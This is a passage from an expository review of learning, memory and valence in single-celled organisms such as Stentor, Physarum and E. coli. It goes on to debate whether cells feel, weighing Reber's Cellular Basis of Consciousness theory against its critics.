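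A single store can also produce faster relearning, as Smart and colleagues argued in 2024. If each tap adds one unit to a store that decays with a time constant of one hour, and the cell stops contracting once the store holds 30 units, a cell tapped every minute stops after 42 taps. After 60 taps the store holds about 38 units, and after an hour's rest it holds 14. The cell then contracts again and appears fully recovered, but in a second series it needs only 25 taps to stop.

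This cell is a strict on-off switch, the exception that the Harvard researchers allowed for in their study of 144,000 responses. If the response falls smoothly as the trace x rises, their phase portraits are evidence against a single store. Faster relearning is therefore stronger evidence for a second store when the response changes gradually with the trace than when it switches abruptly.

The effect of the interval between taps is harder to explain with one store, whatever the shape of the response. Sixty taps a minute apart leave 38 units in the store, while sixty taps three minutes apart leave 19, because more drains away between them. After an hour's rest, 14 and 7 units remain, so the cells tapped every minute should have recovered less, but in the Harvard data they had recovered more. The calculation already allows for the longer training at three-minute intervals, so the length of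 the training can't explain the mismatch between a single store of this kind and the data.

### Two stores in a chain

In 1993 the psychologist John Staddon proposed solving this by connecting stores in a chain, so that a fast store weakens the signal before passing it to a slow one. The fuller the fast store is, the less it lets through, so more of each tap reaches the slow store when the fast one has time to drain between taps. Suppose half of each tap reaches the slow store when taps come every minute, and 90 percent when they come every three minutes. Sixty taps of one unit each then add 30 units to the slow store in the first case and 54 in the second. If the slow store hardly drains during this time, the cells tapped less often take longer to recover, as they did in the Harvard experiment.

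In *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary cell chemistry could do what Staddon's non-molecular model did. Their main model links two copies of a circuit in which a stimulus activates both a response and a memory, and the memory suppresses the response. The first circuit's response is the input to the second. Each part of the circuit is a protein that enzymes switch between active and inactive forms, for example by adding or removing phosphate.

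The researchers gave the model regular pulses until the response changed by less than 1 percent from one pulse to the next. They counted the model as recovered when a test pulse produced a response within 5 percent of the original. Time and strength are in arbitrary units.

| Time between pulses | Strength of pulses | Pulses needed to habituate | Time needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 14 | 1,549 |
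| 20 | 10 | 22 | 1,914 |
| 25 | 10 | 25 | 2,063 |
| 15 | 20 | 32 | 2,291 |
| 15 | 30 | 40 | 2,600 |

Habituation and recovery were both faster with more frequent pulses and slower with stronger ones. The two memories had time constants of about 26 and 680 units. As the pulses became more frequent, the fast memory rose and the slow one fell, as in Staddon's chain. The slow memory also sped up relearning, and it lengthened recovery when the pulses continued past the plateau. The model showed seven of the ten hallmarks, including every one that involves a single kind of stimulus. An extensive search found no single circuit that gave the right effect of frequency.

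Three other chained designs also worked, and all had a fast and a slow memory, so the conclusion depends less on one choice of circuit. Recovery in the model is quick at first and then slow, as Wood saw in *Stentor* and others have seen in the sea slug *Aplysia*.

But Eckert and colleagues used a search algorithm to find parameter values that produced the desired effects of frequency and strength, so the model shows that such chemistry is possible but doesn't show that any cell uses it. In *How Cells Habituate*, Harvard Medical School's report on the work, Pesheva writes that single-celled organisms exhibit habituation, but the new results came entirely from computer simulations. The relearning test also began halfway through the recovery period, before the response had fully returned, so it doesn't separate a distinct memory from incomplete recovery. The phase portraits were meant to solve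 this problem.

In 2024 Rajan and Marshall noted that no one had tested whether recovery in single cells depends on the frequency of the stimuli, and they called for experiments. The Harvard measurements have since supported that half of the prediction. The other half is less certain, because cells tapped every one, two or three minutes needed about the same number of taps to reach their halfway point. The prediction concerns the approach to the plateau, while the experiment measured the halfway point, which may explain part of the difference.

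### Habituation from pressure at the front and rear of a slime mold

In August 2026 Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, published a model of how *Physarum* gets used to quinine bridges. Unlike the model of Eckert and colleagues, it has no separate memory protein. It treats the slime mold as two connected parts, and its speed depends on the difference in fluid pressure between them:

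speed = γ(p_r − p_f)

Here p_r is the pressure at the rear, which pushes the cell forward, and p_f is the pressure at the front, which pushes it back. The factor γ converts the difference into speed. A chemical inside the cell controls the pressure in each part and diffuses between them. Quinine changes how fast the front makes and breaks down this chemical, so the front pressure rises and the cell slows down. Over the following hours, diffusion raises the pressure at the rear too.

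With the fitted values, the difference between front and rear returns to normal with a time constant of about two hours once the quinine is gone. The overall pressure takes about 45 hours to dissipate. The next day, the slime mold crosses a plain bridge at its normal speed because speed depends only on the difference, but its overall pressure is still raised, a remaining trace of the quinine.

That trace affects how the cell responds when it meets quinine again. In the model, the front of the cell breaks down the chemical about 13 times faster under quinine than the rear does. If both pressures start higher by the same amount, the front loses more of the increase than the rear, so the difference that drives the cell forward shrinks less. Each day of training raises the starting pressure by less than the day before, and the crossing time levels off.

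The model uses two linear equations for the pressures and seven adjustable numbers. It reproduces the decline in crossing time, its recovery after days on plain bridges, and the steady speed on plain bridges, with a typical error of 0.9 hours. In practice it has one memory, the overall pressure, and it does not reproduce the effect of frequency. This failure agrees with what Eckert and colleagues found for a single circuit. The model introduces the idea that a large cell could store its history in the distribution of one chemical, without a second substance to hold the memory.

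The team fitted the model to crossing times that Boisseau and colleagues had already published, so the model has not yet predicted a new result. It also does not explain why slime molds trained on quinine in that experiment still avoided caffeine, because nothing in the equations ties the raised pressure to quinine. If caffeine acted on the front in the same way as quinine, the trained cells should have tolerated it too. Nishi and colleagues discuss ATP and calcium among the chemicals that could be involved. Measuring these two at the front and rear of trained slime molds before they reach the next bridge would show whether the trace exists.

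### Spaced training in human cells

Koshland, who had worked on bacterial chemotaxis, later looked for habituation in mammalian cells. In the 1990s he and his coworkers repeatedly stimulated PC12 cells, a line from a rat tumor, and measured how much noradrenaline they released. According to Eckert and colleagues, the release habituated to several chemicals and declined faster with frequent or weak stimulation. Koshland's results had almost no influence at the time.

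In 2024 Kukushkin and colleagues used non-neuronal human cells to test whether the advantage of spaced training depends on a nervous system. Training an animal can release serotonin, which starts a chain of signals in its neurons. According to The Scientist, the non-neuronal cells have no serotonin receptors but contain two enzymes from later in the chain, PKA and PKC. The team therefore activated these enzymes directly with two drugs, forskolin and a phorbol ester.

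Some cells received four short pulses separated by breaks, and others received one continuous pulse. The spaced pulses made the cells glow more brightly and for longer. The glow came from luciferase, which the cells made when CREB, a memory-related protein, was active. This luciferase breaks down quickly, so a lasting glow meant that the luciferase gene was still active, not that old luciferase had accumulated. Spacing also made the activation of CREB and ERK, an enzyme that can activate CREB, stronger and longer-lasting. Blocking either one eliminated the advantage of spacing, which is better evidence for their role than the rise in activity alone.

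Simple saturation could give spaced pulses this advantage. If a signal reaches its maximum after three minutes and needs a ten-minute break before it can fire again, twelve continuous minutes of stimulation would trigger it once, while four three-minute pulses with ten-minute breaks between them would trigger it four times. Pla-Mauri and Solé treat the spacing effect as something engineers could build into cells with a small gene circuit. That makes the effect easier to explain and weaker evidence of anything mental. The human cells retained information about the timing of the pulses, but they had nothing to associate.

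### Conditioning in simulated gene networks

Genes form networks because their products switch other genes on or off, and a network's current activity can depend on its past. In 2021 Surama Biswas, Santosh Manicka, Erik Hoel and Michael Levin searched published models of such networks for several kinds of memory, including Pavlovian conditioning. For conditioning, they looked for sets of three genes in which stimulating the first always activated the third, while stimulating the second did not at first. In some networks, after the first two genes had been stimulated together, stimulating the second alone activated the third, even though the connections between the genes had not changed.

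A gene network can store a learned association if it has more than one stable state. Suppose a food signal always activates a response gene. A memory gene switches on when the food signal and a heat signal arrive together, and then keeps itself on. While the memory gene is on, heat can activate the response gene too. Heat has no effect at first, but after one brief pairing it produces the response on its own, and this change lasts. In 2009 Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues designed gene circuits that might allow a bacterium to learn associations.

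The three-gene example would fail the stricter test of conditioning. In Rescorla's random control, heat does not predict food, but the two occasionally coincide by chance, and a single coincidence is enough to switch on the memory gene. To learn prediction, the circuit would also need to weaken the link whenever heat came without food. Even then, a simulation shows only what a network could do under the assumed conditions. Researchers can set any simulated gene to any level for as long as they like, while a living cell may never receive such a clean signal.

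### Anticipation that evolved

Some bacteria prepare for an event without having learned to do so. As *E. coli* travels down a mammal's gut, it usually meets lactose, the sugar in milk, before maltose. In 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported that lactose also switches on some of the genes for using maltose, but not the reverse. The cells therefore prepare for the sugar that usually comes next.

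The link between lactose and this response is in the cell's genes, so a cell that has never met either sugar responds in the same way. An experimenter who saw only the response could mistake it for conditioning, with lactose as the signal. The researchers also examined a strain that had grown for 500 generations with lactose and no maltose after it, and found that the early response to lactose had disappeared. Cells that wasted less energy on preparing for maltose had presumably left more descendants, so the population changed without any individual cell unlearning the response.

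Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie described a similar case in 2008. When *E. coli* enters a mammal, it first gets warmer and then has less oxygen, and warming alone shifts its gene activity toward life without oxygen. When the team grew bacteria in conditions that reversed this pattern, the link weakened over generations.

In the slime molds that slowed down when a cold spell was due, the interval depended on what those particular cells had gone through. An experimenter can distinguish a learned response from an evolved one by comparing genetically identical cells with different histories, since only a learned response should differ between them.

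### Memory or mere persistence

Almost everything physical bears traces of its past. Even if we count only traces that change later behavior as memory, we include many that people would hesitate to call memories. In a borderline case from 2014, Guillaume Lambert and Edo Kussell switched *E. coli* back and forth between glucose and lactose. When lactose returned within about ten generations, the cells started using it with much less delay, because they had inherited leftover proteins for digesting it. The number of these proteins per cell halves with each division unless the cells make more. They carry useful information about the lineage's past, but they are also just digestive proteins that have not yet been diluted away.

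A stricter definition of memory could require that the cell have a process for writing the trace, and that the trace affect behavior through some path other than damage or simple leftovers. The methyl groups of *E. coli* easily meet this definition, because dedicated enzymes add and remove them according to the receptors' activity, and they adjust the response to the next change. Absorbed salt in a slime mold may not meet it, if the salt affects behavior only by reducing the difference in salt between the inside and the outside. The raised pressure in the model of Nishi and colleagues is harder to classify, because the chemical that would hold the trace also moves the cell.

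Two findings count against the possibility that habituation in *Stentor* is wear rather than memory, with taps breaking the touch receptors and the cell later repairing them. Harder taps should cause more wear, but they produce less habituation. Kinase inhibitors also impair habituation, although a receptor should not need a working kinase to break.

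## Studies of attraction and avoidance in cells

Methyl groups let *E. coli* detect whether a chemical is becoming more or less concentrated. They work by the same rule for attractants and repellents, so they don't explain why the cell swims toward sugar and away from acid. Calling sugar "good" for a bacterium could just mean that the cell moves toward it. It could also mean that sugar helps the cell survive, or that the cell seeks sugar when short of energy. These three usually occur together, so an experimenter has to separate them to find out what makes sugar good for the cell.

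In *Valuing what happens*, Pamela Lyon and Franz Kuchling take an approach they call biogenic, which derives valence from what any organism must do to stay alive rather than from human emotion. An organism that could not tell advantage from harm would soon die, so on this account even bacteria need valence, whether or not they feel anything. In her earlier review, Lyon looked for the bacterial equivalent of brain structures such as the amygdala, which appraise what a signal means for an animal. She concluded that bacteria have no such structure and that the value of a signal is implicit in the processes that control the flagellar motors or turn a cell into a spore.

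The account is easy to satisfy because it implies that almost any useful response contains a valuation. It also doesn't settle whether valuation involves feeling. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* cites Lyon for the idea that valence informs what an organism does next, but points out that many choices are automatic and so need not involve affect. More specific questions are what determines the direction of a cell's response and whether that direction changes with the cell's needs.

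### One receptor, two directions

Citrate and malate are small acids that cells make and consume as they extract energy from food. In *Attractant and repellent induce opposing changes in the four-helix bundle ligand-binding domain*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that the bacterium *Comamonas testosteroni* can respond to them in opposite ways through a single receptor, MCP2201. They took a strain that lacked all its chemoreceptor genes and restored only the gene for MCP2201.

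The team put a droplet of these bacteria two centimeters from an agar plug containing one of the acids. A day later they measured how far the colony had spread toward the plug (D₁) and away from it (D₂), and calculated a response index:

RI = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

An index of 0.5 means no preference. The index for citrate was 0.62, so the colony had spread about 1.6 times as far toward the plug as away from it. With malate, the index was 0.39, and the colony had spread only about two-thirds as far toward the plug as away. The plates contained no other source of carbon, so the bacteria must have been living on the malate they avoided.

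X-ray images showed malate in the same pocket of the receptor that holds citrate, touching a slightly different set of amino acids. Guo and colleagues replaced several of these, one at a time, with the small amino acid alanine. The replacement at position 105 abolished the response to malate. The replacement at position 108 turned the response into attraction, and the index rose to 0.65. These mutants still swam toward citrate. Four methods support the finding that malate normally repels, but only the plates support the reversal. The altered receptor also bound malate about 50 times more weakly than normal. *Deciphering Bacterial Chemorepulsion* (Fu and Feng, 2024) describes a similar case in *E. coli*, where one substitution in the receptor Tsr turned the amino acid leucine from a repellent into an attractant.

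It is less clear how one pocket can produce two signals. In purified fragments of the receptor, malate held two copies together and citrate separated them, and the two compounds moved the end of a helix leading toward the membrane in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues caution that complete receptors sit in tight clusters, where they could hardly separate so freely, and that crystal packing may have distorted the helix.

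The team also joined the outer part of MCP2201 to the inner parts of receptors from other species, so the hybrids bound malate in the same pocket but responded to it differently. *E. coli* with one of these hybrids swam away from malate. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a hybrid that controls biofilm, the layer in which bacteria settle on a surface, led the cells to make more of it as malate increased. The effect of the internal signal also differs between species. Fu and Feng explain that attractants lower the amount of CheY carrying phosphate in *E. coli* but raise it in *Bacillus subtilis*, whose motors respond to it in the opposite way.

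Whether a cell approaches or avoids a chemical therefore depends on the whole path from receptor to motor. The response also need not match the chemical's benefit to the cell. The substitution at position 108 changed a receptor but not the cell's metabolism, so malate was presumably as nourishing as before, yet the bacteria now approached it.

If these bacteria feel nothing, the substitution changed only their reaction to malate, but if they do feel something, it may also have changed malate from unpleasant to pleasant. The colonies would look the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true. The small size of the change isn't evidence against feeling either. If a surgeon could connect a person's bitter taste receptors to the nerves for sweetness, the person would probably start to seek out bitter food and enjoy it.

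### Chemicals that bacteria pursue but cannot use

In the 1960s many biologists thought that bacteria find food by sensing the energy they get from it. Julius Adler tested this idea on *E. coli* in a 1969 article that the biologist Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*, a lecture at the Collège de France. Adler pushed a fine glass tube of the test chemical into a drop of bacteria, waited an hour, and rinsed the outside of the tube. He then spread its contents on a plate and counted the colonies the next day to find out how many cells had swum in.

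Some chemicals fed the bacteria without attracting them. *E. coli* grew on glycerol and readily burned pyruvate, but did not gather in tubes containing either. The bacteria still pursued other attractants when pyruvate was present, so it had not disabled their swimming. They were strongly attracted to serine, an amino acid that the cell converts into pyruvate before using it. If they had been sensing a chemical's value as food, pyruvate should have attracted them too.

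Other chemicals attracted bacteria that could not use them. Adler tested two mutant strains that lacked the three enzymes that process galactose. One strain had a fault in each of the three genes, and the other was missing the genes. Both swam strongly toward galactose. He had purified the sugar, so traces of glucose could not explain the attraction. He concluded that extensive metabolism of a chemical was "not required, or sufficient, for chemotaxis" and that the cells detect the attractant itself.

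Later work weakened half of this case. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) cites a finding by Zhulin and collaborators that *E. coli* does swim toward glycerol, at concentrations similar to those Adler used. Researchers have also linked metabolism to the cell's responses to oxygen, proline and succinate. These findings show that *E. coli* can also sense its energy supply. They don't undermine the galactose experiment, since the mutants got no energy from the sugar they pursued.

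Another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, behaves much more as the older theory predicted. It is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but cannot feed it. If an experimenter blocks its ability to use one food, it stops swimming toward that food but still swims toward others. When it already has a usable food, it stops swimming toward the other attractants tested.

### Steering by metabolism alone

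Egbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of chemotaxis. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, receptors control the motors regardless of the cell's current metabolism. In metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, metabolism influences the path from receptor to motor. In metabolism-based chemotaxis, metabolism controls the motors directly, and the cell needs no receptors.

To find out how much the last arrangement could achieve, they simulated a very simple cell. It contains a catalyst that makes more of itself from two resources, one supplying material and the other energy. The catalyst constantly breaks down, so it disappears if the resources run out. The cell's chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A cell in rich surroundings therefore tumbles so often that it hardly moves, while one in poor surroundings wanders until it reaches somewhere better.

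When the team released 100 of these cells in a square with a single source of food, they gathered around it. With a second kind of food spread evenly through the square, they had enough everywhere and mostly stayed put. A chemical that interfered with their metabolism repelled them because it reduced the catalyst and set them moving again until they had moved away from it. They had no receptor for this poison, so in principle any new poison that harmed metabolism in the same way would also have repelled them, whereas a cell that relies on receptors avoids only the poisons its receptors detect.

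Egbert and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept, not as a description of any real bacterium. There is some evidence for a similar mechanism, since *E. coli* can still perform chemotaxis after losing most of the usual signaling proteins.

Whether a cell steers by its receptors alone or by its metabolism affects whether one can say that it values anything. Suppose an experimenter replaces all the galactose around a bacterium with a chemical that fits the galactose receptor but cannot feed the cell. If receptors alone guide the cell, it will pursue the chemical until it starves. One could argue that such a cell values nothing, because it just reacts through receptors that natural selection favored for detecting chemicals that helped its ancestors. A cell that steers by its metabolism would leave, because its response depends on whether the chemical is helping it now.

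This argument would also imply that people who enjoy saccharin don't value sweetness, since saccharin doesn't feed them, and nobody concludes that. A response to a food substitute can be a valuation that is sometimes wrong. Metabolism gives the cell a way to correct the mistake without evolutionary change. That makes *Azospirillum* a better candidate than Adler's galactose mutants for an organism to which things matter, but it is still a modest qualification. In the simulation, a single number going up or down produced the same correction, and no one thinks the simulated cells were better off when it went up.

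### When more of a good thing repels

Whether a cell approaches or avoids a chemical can also depend on the dose. *Bacillus subtilis* swims toward phenol at concentrations of a few micromoles per liter and away from it at concentrations a thousand times higher. Fu and Feng report that the receptors HemAT and McpC produce the attraction and McpA produces the repulsion. *E. coli* likewise approaches low concentrations of leucine and valine and avoids high ones, possibly because large amounts are toxic to it.

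Two opposing reactions are enough to make a cell approach a chemical at low concentrations and avoid it at high ones. In an invented example, one receptor pushes the cell to run with a strength of c/(c + 1), and another pushes it to tumble with a strength of 3c/(c + 100), where c is the concentration in micromoles per liter. The cell responds to changes in these strengths as it swims. If c rises from 1 to 2, the push to run grows from 0.50 to 0.67 and the push to tumble only from 0.03 to 0.06, so the cell keeps going. If c rises from 100 to 200, the push to run barely changes because the first receptor is almost saturated, but the push to tumble grows from 1.5 to 2.0, so the cell turns away.

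The balance between two receptors attracts this cell to small amounts of phenol and repels it from large ones. The cell has no separate representation of phenol as good in small amounts and bad in large ones, and its response need not match what benefits it. *E. coli* shows the opposite pattern with dopamine, avoiding concentrations below 1 millimole per liter and approaching a concentration of 10. Fu and Feng describe how indole, a chemical common in the gut, repels *E. coli* quickly at low concentrations and attracts it slowly at high ones. They suggest that indole may repel or attract invading bacteria depending on how well the bacteria have adapted to it.

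### Slime molds between food and light

Experiments on *Physarum* can measure how much of a good, such as food, outweighs a different kind of harm, such as light. Light makes the slime mold's nuclei degenerate and slows its growth, according to *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within patch*. In *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, Latty and Beekman (2010) gave plasmodia a choice between food in the light and food in the dark. Their review, *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015), reports that the plasmodia preferred the poorer food in the dark unless the lit food was at least about five times as concentrated.

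Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues found a similar compromise in the route a plasmodium takes. When its tube had to cross a brightly lit area to connect two pieces of food, the tube bent so that more of its length lay in the dark, much as a ray of light bends on entering water. The stronger the light, the more the tube bent. It is as though the plasmodium minimized

d + r × l

where d is the length of tube in the dark, l the length in the light, and r the extra cost of light. If the whole dish is lit, r raises the cost of every route equally and the shortest one is still the best. Reid reports that tubes did take the same path in fully lit dishes as in fully dark ones.

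Audrey Dussutour and colleagues offered each plasmodium 11 foods with different ratios of protein to carbohydrate, none of which matched the ratio on which slime molds do best. The plasmodia spread over several foods and so came close to the ideal mixture. A fixed attraction to protein would have led them to the food richest in protein and kept them there. If the ideal were 60 percent protein and the only foods contained 80 and 40 percent, a plasmodium would do best to take half its intake from each. The value of eating more of either food would depend on what the plasmodium had already taken in.

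Latty and Beekman also looked for the decoy effect, well known in human shoppers, in which adding a third option worse than the other two changes which of those two is preferred. This should not happen if the two are compared by their absolute value. In an experiment Latty and Beekman published in 2011, the options differed in food quality and light. Reid reports that the plasmodia had no preference between two such options until a third, inferior one shifted their choice. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* gives a slightly different account, in which starved plasmodia already favored one food and chose it much more often once a worse third food was available.

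### A common scale or competing reactions

The trade-off between food and light suggests that a slime mold converts both into a single measure of value. Some philosophers define valence as such a measure. Mikhalevich cites Walter Veit's view that valence evolved as a common currency for choosing between actions, reflecting each action's worth to the animal's fitness. A common currency would not show that the choice feels like anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* makes this point about a similar proposal by the physiologist Michel Cabanac, in which pleasure is the currency. Such a currency could explain an animal's choices even if some of them involved no conscious pleasure.

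The experiments on single pairs do not test whether the plasmodium weighs light, cold and food on a common scale. Suppose it chooses food in the light over food in the dark only when the lit food is five times as rich, and food in a cold spot over food in a warm one only when the cold food is twice as rich. If it uses a common scale, it should choose lit food over cold food when the lit food is more than two and a half times as rich. If the actual figure were one or ten, the plasmodium would be settling each conflict separately.

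Beekman and Latty interpret the decoy effect as a sign that slime molds value options relative to one another, not on an absolute scale. They add that humans, bees, birds and individual ants do the same, so the effect occurs both with and without neurons. However, another experiment shows that absolute value also matters. Plasmodia given three equally good foods decided faster when all three were rich than when all three were poor. If only the comparison mattered, both decisions should have taken equally long.

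The decoy effect might come from positive feedback rather than from valuing whole options. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* explores this explanation, treating the slime mold as a distributed system, like an ant colony. When part of the plasmodium touches food, it draws in fluid, which strengthens its pull. A decoy could change the choice just by diverting slightly more fluid from the arm on one of the original foods than from the arm on the other, and feedback would then enlarge the difference. An experimenter could test this by moving the decoy without changing its quality. If its position determined which food gained, local competition would be the better explanation.

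*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes worms that preferred odor A to odor B and B to C, but preferred C to A. No single scale can produce this cycle, because A would have to rank above C. The study traced the inconsistency to how odors interact within individual sensory neurons.

Local reactions can also produce fairly good decisions. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) placed plasmodia between two strips with different numbers of food sites, a version of the problem a gambler faces with two slot machines. The plasmodia explored both strips and then committed to one. Of ten possible rules, the one that best matched their behavior made the chance of exploring a strip proportional to the number of rewards already found there. This rule performs nearly as well as the mathematically ideal strategy, which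 requires estimating future rewards. Reid notes that a slime mold can follow the rule without any central comparison, since each area only has to grow where it has found food.

The evidence therefore favors competing local reactions, linked by the fluid that all parts of the cell share. Mass that flows to one patch is not available to another, which limits the competition and gives a slime mold a common currency in a weak sense. The simulated cells of Egbert and colleagues have a common currency in a stronger sense. Given two kinds of resource and a toxin, they gathered where the combination kept their catalyst levels high, not where either resource peaked.

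### Four properties of functional valence

The experiments support treating functional valence as a matter of degree. The least demanding property is a sign, meaning that the organism consistently approaches some things and avoids others. Valence is richer if the response depends on the organism's internal state, if the organism weighs different kinds of goods against each other, and if it revises its response through learning. These properties need not appear in this order.

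| Organism | Sign | Internal state | Trade-offs | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. testosteroni* | Yes, for citrate and malate | No clear test | No clear test | No clear test |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Partly, through its energy supply | Opposing signals combine, but no measured exchange rate | No; its adaptation is sensory and its anticipation evolved |
| *Azospirillum brasilense* | Yes | Yes; other usable food stops the pursuit | No clear test | No clear test |
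| *Stentor* | Yes | No clear test | No clear test | Habituation; association unproven |
| *Paramecium* | Yes | No clear test | No clear test | Probable association of vibration with shock |
| *Amoeba proteus* | Yes | No clear test | Conflict between food signal and current, at one strength only | Probable reversal, from one research group |
| *Physarum* | Yes | Yes, for diet and hunger | Yes, food against light | Habituation; association unproven |

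The most complete evidence comes from *Physarum*. In one experiment on hunger, plasmodia set out for food soonest when they were starved and a neighbor was well fed. Hunger may also affect how well they choose. In *Speed–accuracy trade-offs during foraging decisions in the acellular slime mould Physarum polycephalum*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested hunger and light as sources of stress and found that plasmodia, like animals, trade speed against accuracy. Beekman and Latty report that the faster a plasmodium decided, the less likely it was to pick the best food.

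Of the capacities considered here, learning has the weakest support in *Physarum*. Habituation to quinine revises its response to a bitter bridge, making the bridge less aversive, but this change need not reflect anything about what the bridge leads to. A stronger form of revision would change the response to a stimulus because of what followed it. The amoebae that crawled to the "wrong" electrode may have done this, and if so, they reversed their response without any mutation.

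An experimenter could look for such learning in a slime mold by measuring how much richer food in the light has to be than food in the dark before plasmodia accept it. One group would first repeatedly find rich food in the light, while a second group would get the same light and food at separate times. If the first group then accepted lit food at three times the concentration and the second still required five, the first group would have learned that light is worth the risk. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues came close to this design using salt, but their plasmodia became more averse to salt even though taking the risk led to better food.

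## Arguments that cells feel, and the replies

A plasmodium has functional valence if it accepts food in bright light only when that food is about five times as rich as food in the dark. But it would make the same choices whether or not the light felt unpleasant. People who think that cells feel therefore need an argument beyond the experiments.

In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), the philosopher Evan Thompson distinguishes three positions, using terms adapted from the zoologist Ernst Haeckel (1892). Panpsychists think all matter feels, biopsychists think all living things feel, and zoopsychists think only animals feel. Biopsychists usually add that nothing lifeless feels, but Thompson sets that claim aside.

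### The argument from behavior

The best-known biopsychist theory is the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC), which the psychologist Arthur Reber proposed in 2016 and later developed with František Baluška and William Miller. Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, hold that all living organisms, and no others, are conscious and self-aware and have experiences that feel good or bad. Their first argument starts from what bacteria do:

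1. Bacteria learn, remember, find their way, make decisions and cooperate.
2. A set of mindless mechanisms built by genes could not do all this.
3. So bacteria have minds and feel.

Reber and colleagues support the second premise by arguing that a sentient first cell would explain all the abilities at once, whereas otherwise evolution would have had to produce each one separately. According to Thompson, Reber and Baluška also argue that behavior without sentience could only be fixed and reflex-like, which would not have kept the first cells alive in a changing world.

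The first premise overstates the evidence. Reber and colleagues credit bacteria with associative learning, but Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, argue that no one has convincingly shown it. They say the known cases of anticipation in bacteria evolved over generations, and that most bacterial sensory pathways work independently, with no shared decision process. They also warn against reading too much into superficial similarities to animals. For example, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* swims toward GABA, a signaling chemical in the human brain, because the plant roots it infects release GABA.

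Woodruff (2016), in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, disputes the second premise. He reasons that if sentience is real and has a function, it should show up somewhere in the mechanism of chemotaxis. Biologists know the genes for the receptor, the proteins that carry its signal, and the motor, which requires about thirty genes. Together these explain why the cell turns, and sentience would add nothing to the explanation.

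Woodruff's reply removes a reason for thinking that bacteria feel, but it doesn't show that they feel nothing. A complete account of how nerve cells make a person cry out at a burn would also include only channels, currents and chemicals, and the burn would still hurt. We believe it hurts because we have felt burns ourselves, not because the account leaves something unexplained. Reber could also reply that sentience is part of the mechanism, not an extra step in it. But then we would expect the same behavior whether or not the bacterium feels, so the behavior can't be evidence either way.

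Robinson and colleagues go further than Woodruff, saying that a few molecular reactions and a simple set of equations account for chemotaxis, "leaving no place for consciousness or volitional decisions." This claim is too strong, because physiologists also describe the firing of a neuron with a few equations. If a mechanism that can be described this way ruled out feeling, it would rule out feeling in people too.

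Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues give a better reply to the claim that mindless behavior must be rigid. In *Debunking a myth*, a critique of plant consciousness, they object that CBC supporters treat every cellular action as either hard-wired or conscious. Chemotaxis shows there are other possibilities, since methylation adjusts *E. coli* to new sugar levels by a simple chemical rule.

The argument that cells with minds also have feelings depends partly on how words are defined. Reber and colleagues treat "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms because they think much of the dispute is about labels. Robinson and colleagues reply that this hides the difference between processing information and feeling. In *All living organisms are sentient*, Reber, Baluska and Miller (2022) describe valenced experiences as "feelings as states of preference". By that definition, bacteria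 that swim away from malate have a feeling about it, but it remains unclear whether malate is unpleasant for them.

In *Sentient plants?* (2018), Reber agreed with two critics, Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, that he had failed to provide supporting data, and offered what he called a partial remedy. His theory has since become more ambitious. Robinson and colleagues say it at first gave cells only the most basic kind of consciousness. Reber and colleagues now write that each cell in a body must "know that it knows" and know that other cells know. Psychologists call the ability to attribute knowledge to others a theory of mind, and Robinson and colleagues say there is experimental evidence of it only in humans, apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows. Nothing in the behavior of bacteria supports such a claim. A defender of the argument would do better to drop the claim and keep the original, more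 modest theory.

### The argument from evolution

The CBC's second argument doesn't depend on how clever bacteria are:

1. People feel, and they descend from single cells.
2. If the first cells felt nothing, some later animal must have been the first to feel, although its ancestors did not.
3. No one can explain how neurons, or anything else, produced feeling in that animal.
4. So feeling was probably there from the first cell.

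Reber and colleagues call this problem the "Emergentist's Dilemma". They ask how birds could have been the first to feel if the species before them were "dumb as rocks". They also complain that scientists who require a nervous system never say which of its features creates consciousness. The origin of life looks like a less arbitrary place to draw the line than some point in animal evolution, because it is already a major boundary in nature.

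The second premise assumes that feeling is either wholly present or wholly absent. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Thompson discusses, thinks it comes in degrees. If so, there need not have been a first animal that felt, just as no Latin-speaking parents ever raised a child who spoke Italian. Godfrey-Smith recognizes that these degrees might extend all the way down to bacteria, and calls this the biggest recurring uncertainty in writing his book. He still decides against sentience in bacteria because, when he looks at what they do, feeling "just seems to not be part of the picture".

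Other critics accept that feeling began in animals and deny that this is mysterious in principle. Mallatt and Feinberg, in *Consciousness is not inherent in but emergent from life*, point out that evolution often produces new features, and argue that consciousness arose as nervous systems became more elaborate. *Neurobiological emergentism*, published in 2025, also treats sensing in single cells as an early emergent feature that can occur without a nervous system or sentience. Reber and colleagues answer that dramatic gains such as flight and color vision all had precursors in ancient microbes. But the microbes that had precursors of flight could not fly, so microbes could likewise have had precursors of feeling without feeling anything.

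The third premise causes the most trouble for the CBC itself, because no one can explain how the first cell came to feel either. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it largely to research on the origin of life. That research may not find a sharp line between chemistry and life. Thompson describes synthetic chemical systems that make and renew their own membranes but have no metabolism inside them. If similar systems preceded the first cells, the change from chemistry to life was gradual too, and defenders of the CBC would have to say at what point feeling began.

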